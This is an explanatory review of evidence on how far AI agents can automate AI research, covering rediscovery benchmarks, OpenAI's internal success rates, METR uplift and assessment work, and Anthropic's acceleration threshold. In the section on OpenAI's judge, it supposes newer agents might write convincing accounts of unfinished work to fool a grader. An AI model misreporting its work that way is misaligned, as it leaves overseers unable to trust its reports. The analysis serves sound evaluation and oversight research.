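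The last objection is about the team's own opinions. Some of its leading members have argued that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon, and Kapoor co-wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*. The team chose the questions, designed the scaffold and interpreted the logs, so their expectations could have influenced any of these steps. They disclose this, brought in collaborators with different views and invite critics to work with them on later studies. The published logs and reviews probably help more, because readers can use them to check the team's interpretation.

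Kirgis and colleagues planned further runs on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, though Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable's abilities in advanced AI research. Several stronger models have appeared since, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The scores of 1 and 2 measure agents from mid-2026 and may already be too low for current ones.

### Rediscovering published findings

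In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung reported a much more favourable result. They tested Station, a simulated research community in which six agents choose their own directions, run experiments and read each other's papers. Two of the agents used Claude Opus 4.8, the model from the shadow evaluations, and the others used Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

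Du and Chung noticed that agents tend to drift from hard questions to easy ones, which they call the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is best. To counter this, they added a supervising agent that makes each of the others commit to a research proposal for a fixed period, and they regularly prompted the agents to consider whether a human researcher would care about what they were doing. Both remedies target much the same weakness that Kirgis and colleagues saw when agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within hours.

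The agents got the questions of three papers that ICLR had selected for talks, plus the materials needed to study them, such as a trained model. They had no access to the web. Before the runs, Du and Chung had split each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts. Their score is the share of these parts that the agents' final report states and supports with evidence:

| Question | Station | AI Scientist-v2 | Codex with several agents |
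|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing AI form plans? | 75.8% | 6.1–19.2% | 6.1% |
| Do language models' outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 32.4–37.0% | 33.3% |
| How do certain networks remember the order of events? | 41.9% | 0–11.1% | 6.7% |
| Average | 62.7% | 14.4–20.6% | 15.4% |

The ranges for AI Scientist-v2 cover three models. All the systems had the same total time for experiments, so Station's large lead supports Cong Lu's view that the scaffold matters. The two remedies explain only part of the lead. Without them, Station's score on the first question fell to 57.9%, still far above the other systems' scores. Station may also have gained from mixing different models.

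The 62.7% score is compatible with the rejections in the shadow evaluations because the two measure different things. Station's agents earned credit for each finding that matched the published paper and lost none for trivial or mistaken claims, whereas a conference reviewer judges the whole paper. The agents also did worst on the most open-ended question, which required them to train the networks themselves. They often worked on improving the networks' memory, which gave them a metric to improve, instead of explaining how the memory works.

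The graders were also different. An agent using GPT-5.5 marked the reports, and Du and Chung say its marks agreed closely with those of an expert who did not know which system had written each report. Since the three papers were already public, the models may have seen some of them in training. But AI Scientist-v2 used the same models and recovered far less, so memorization is unlikely to be the main explanation.

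Two further questions had no published paper to match. For one, the agents studied how a language model can pass on a preference, such as liking cats, through training data containing only numbers. They found that the transfer first grows and then shrinks as the number of adjustable weights increases. Human researchers reported the same pattern in a paper that came out after the models' training data ended. The agents also found a way to restore the transfer where it had failed, a method Du and Chung believe is new. These findings are better evidence of discovery than the rediscovery scores, though Du and Chung picked out the promising ones by hand, much as Sakana's team had picked its papers.

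Ahmed, Amale and colleagues (2026) tested specialised research agents on published studies, including work on drug data and simulated populations. Their paper's title, *Real science is harder than benchmarks*, states their general conclusion. Experts in the field compared the agents' complete papers with the originals. Kirgis and colleagues point out that these experts, unlike the reviewers in their own study, had not written the originals. The experts therefore had less reason to favour the original approach, but they may have known the exact question less well. An agent could also have learned the published answer.

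In all these tests except Sakana's and Intology's, people supplied the research question. Kapoor, quoted by Huxiu, points out that shadow evaluations therefore leave out research taste, the ability to decide what is worth studying. Du and Chung have a little evidence on this. They asked a co-author of the paper on game-playing AI to rate 24 of the agents' research proposals that did not overlap with its findings. The co-author gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5, because they focused on small details that would reveal little about the main question. Chung co-wrote both that paper and the study of Station, so loyalty to the system, if it had any effect, should have raised the ratings. A co-author may still undervalue directions that the original paper didn't take. Mixing in proposals from human researchers, without labelling any of them, would show how much of the low rating is due to the agents.

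## Research work completed inside AI companies

Researchers at AI companies give agents real work every day, so the companies can measure agents without a benchmark. The companies can record what the researchers asked for, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and count how often the agent completed it. Nobody has to invent the tasks, and most have no published answer that a model could have memorized.

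OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents used by the company's research staff completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

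### How OpenAI decides that a task succeeded

An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), explains how the company measured success up to July. OpenAI drew on records covering most use of coding agents in its research organisation. An AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and difficulty was measured by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and its graph of success over time omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

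Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can change the success rate substantially. Suppose 100 tasks include 35 clear successes, 41 clear failures and 24 that nobody can classify. The reported rate is 35/76, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 59%. The excluded tasks are also likely to be more open-ended, since it is easier to confirm that a program runs than that an analysis was sound.

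OpenAI gave no figure in September for how often the judge agreed with the researchers who had set the tasks. Random errors alone would be unlikely to produce a rise like the one from March to October. If a judge passed 10% of failures and failed 10% of successes, measured rates of 23% and 46% would correspond to true rates of about 16% and 45%, a larger improvement than the one measured. It would be a bigger problem if newer agents fooled the judge more often, because they may write more convincing accounts of work they haven't finished.

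The word "unaided" is also important because, in the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. An agent that succeeded at 60% of such tasks would have succeeded at fewer than 30% alone. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with the intervention figure because the definition allows for human help.

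Most of the delegated work also has little to do with choosing a research question. OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about whether agents could choose a direction or notice that a project should change course, which they struggled to do in the shadow evaluations.

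### Researchers choose what to delegate

A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks, whereas researchers hand over work they expect an agent to do well, or work that isn't worth their own time. As agents improve, people trust them with harder work. In this invented example, agents get better at both easy and hard tasks, but their overall success rate doesn't change:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
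| Success on easy tasks | 80% | 90% |
| Success on hard tasks | 30% | 50% |
| Share of delegated tasks that are easy | 80% | 50% |
| Overall success | 70% | 70% |

If researchers had kept delegating the March mixture, the October rate would have been 82% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%).

Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, partly solves this problem. But two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty. Watching a training run for three hours may mostly require patience, while working on model-serving code for three hours may require a detailed understanding of the hardware.

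The mix of delegated tasks can also shift toward easier ones, making progress look faster than it was. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring tasks, where agents consistently succeed 79% of the time, and serving-code tasks, where they consistently succeed 25% of the time. If the share of monitoring tasks rises from 20% to 40%, overall success rises from 36% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI did see monitoring grow during 2026, so some of the rise from 23% to 46% may have come from people learning what to delegate. But it would take a large shift in tasks to double the success rate within one length group, so it seems more likely that most of the rise reflects better agents.

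The median researcher's daily AI use also rose, from more than $600 at list prices in mid-August to $2,400 by the November report. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day. Agents that can make more attempts and do more checking should succeed more often, so part of the improvement may have come from using more computing power. That hardly matters for forecasting how much research agents will do, but it does matter for judging how much the underlying models have improved.

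The amount of agent work is even harder to interpret than the success rate. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. Much of that time may have gone to experiments that nobody would have bothered to run by hand. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind measures like these.

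METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the selection problem by randomly assigning participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. All participants had the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model, and eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

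This is cleaner evidence of improvement than a rising success rate, because nobody could steer the better model towards easier work. But it comes from a pilot, and it compares two models rather than AI help with no help. To make the comparison fair, METR also had to return to a fixed task with a number to improve, much like those in RE-Bench. A company could combine the two approaches by keeping a random sample of delegated tasks and giving them to each new model.

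### When the tests stop ruling anything out

Companies need such a measure because their safety frameworks tie safeguards to how far a model can automate research. Until recently, they relied mainly on a set of automated tests. If a model failed tasks that a junior researcher could do, it clearly couldn't replace one. But once a model passes nearly every test, the results can't show whether it barely meets the threshold or far exceeds it.

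Anthropic's clearest evaluations had saturated by August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which covers the company's risk report from that month. Outside evaluators have similar trouble. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a 2026 METR study of public models by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

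Automated tests still help with weaker models. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 fell below the research threshold because it scored lower than Claude Mythos 5, an already assessed model, on every automated evaluation. This comparison can't show that a model stronger than all its predecessors is below the threshold, and the threshold exists for such models.

The judgement about the strongest models now depends on a mixture of evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, keeps the risk from automated research at "low". Anthropic compared the model with its own research and engineering staff and judged it far less capable. It also measured progress across the whole company and found that the model's effect on the pace of internal research followed existing trends.

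### Asking the staff

In a 2025 survey, Anthropic employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive as a result. By 2026, staff estimated the productivity gain from Claude Mythos at about four times. Anthropic wrote that it took this estimate seriously and that it matched the company's own experience with the model.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research says that, on a straightforward reading, a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI help if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood Research considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

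Part of the difficulty is that people may report how much faster they do the tasks they give to AI. If AI speeds up a share f of someone's work by a factor s, the overall speed-up is

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

A researcher who spends half the week on code and now writes it four times as fast can do the same work 1 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6 times as fast. Research as a whole may speed up by less, because experiments still have to wait for computing power.

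In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the published results of an earlier survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's own research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

If 20 randomly chosen employees all say a model could not replace a junior colleague, the sample is still so small that the 95% confidence interval allows for up to 17% of the whole staff to disagree. A yes-or-no question about replacement also doesn't measure how much a model helps without replacing anyone. METR made a related objection that the report's main argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

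### Has progress doubled?

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has two conditions for acceleration, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects improvement in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. The second is that automated research, rather than more computing power or other inputs, is a plausible cause of the change.

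This threshold suits a company whose tests have saturated, but it requires a measure of "overall capabilities". Anthropic uses AECI, its version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, possibly because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep.

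A threshold of exactly a twofold speedup is hard to apply to an estimate this uncertain. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. Readers of the public report could easily have concluded that the threshold was further away than Anthropic believed.

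The dispute continued in November, when Anthropic stated in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, Anthropic concluded in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that the new model did not meet the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) rejects that conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate, and says that such assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes". Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

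Cotra's case is stronger than it looks from the figure of 1.9 alone. The policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects or has observed, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The baseline may also be too high, because AI was probably already helping somewhat in 2025.

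METR tentatively estimates, however, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. The index also measures well-specified tasks with clear answers. Progress on open-ended work could be slower, and a threshold for overall capabilities should presumably include that work. The evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but the company is too close to it to rely on being below it.

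### What outside assessors can see

All this evidence is valuable because it comes from real work. Nobody narrowed the tasks to make them easier to grade, and a researcher who gets bad code back has good reason to notice. But the companies hold the records, choose which figures to publish and judge the results. Their incentives also vary. OpenAI benefits from high success rates because it sells coding agents and had set itself a public target. A company close to a threshold that would require costly safeguards benefits from a low estimate of acceleration.

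Outsiders have therefore asked to see the data. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its February risk report on internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey, and METR had seen only some of this evidence, through other projects. METR had much better access by the autumn. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

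Access to the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report changed what METR could conclude. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important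 evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Assessments of a single new model are usually less extensive. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) used the model through Anthropic's API, sent the company a questionnaire and interviewed a researcher. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, largely because of its performance on a test of how quickly an agent can get a small language model to train. METR considered full automation of AI research unlikely, but was less certain about this.

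Assessors with access to internal records could also draw a random sample of delegated tasks, ask the researchers who set them whether the results were useful, and compare their answers with the AI judge's marks. The company could publish the agreement rate and the share of tasks it had left out as uncertain without revealing what the tasks were.
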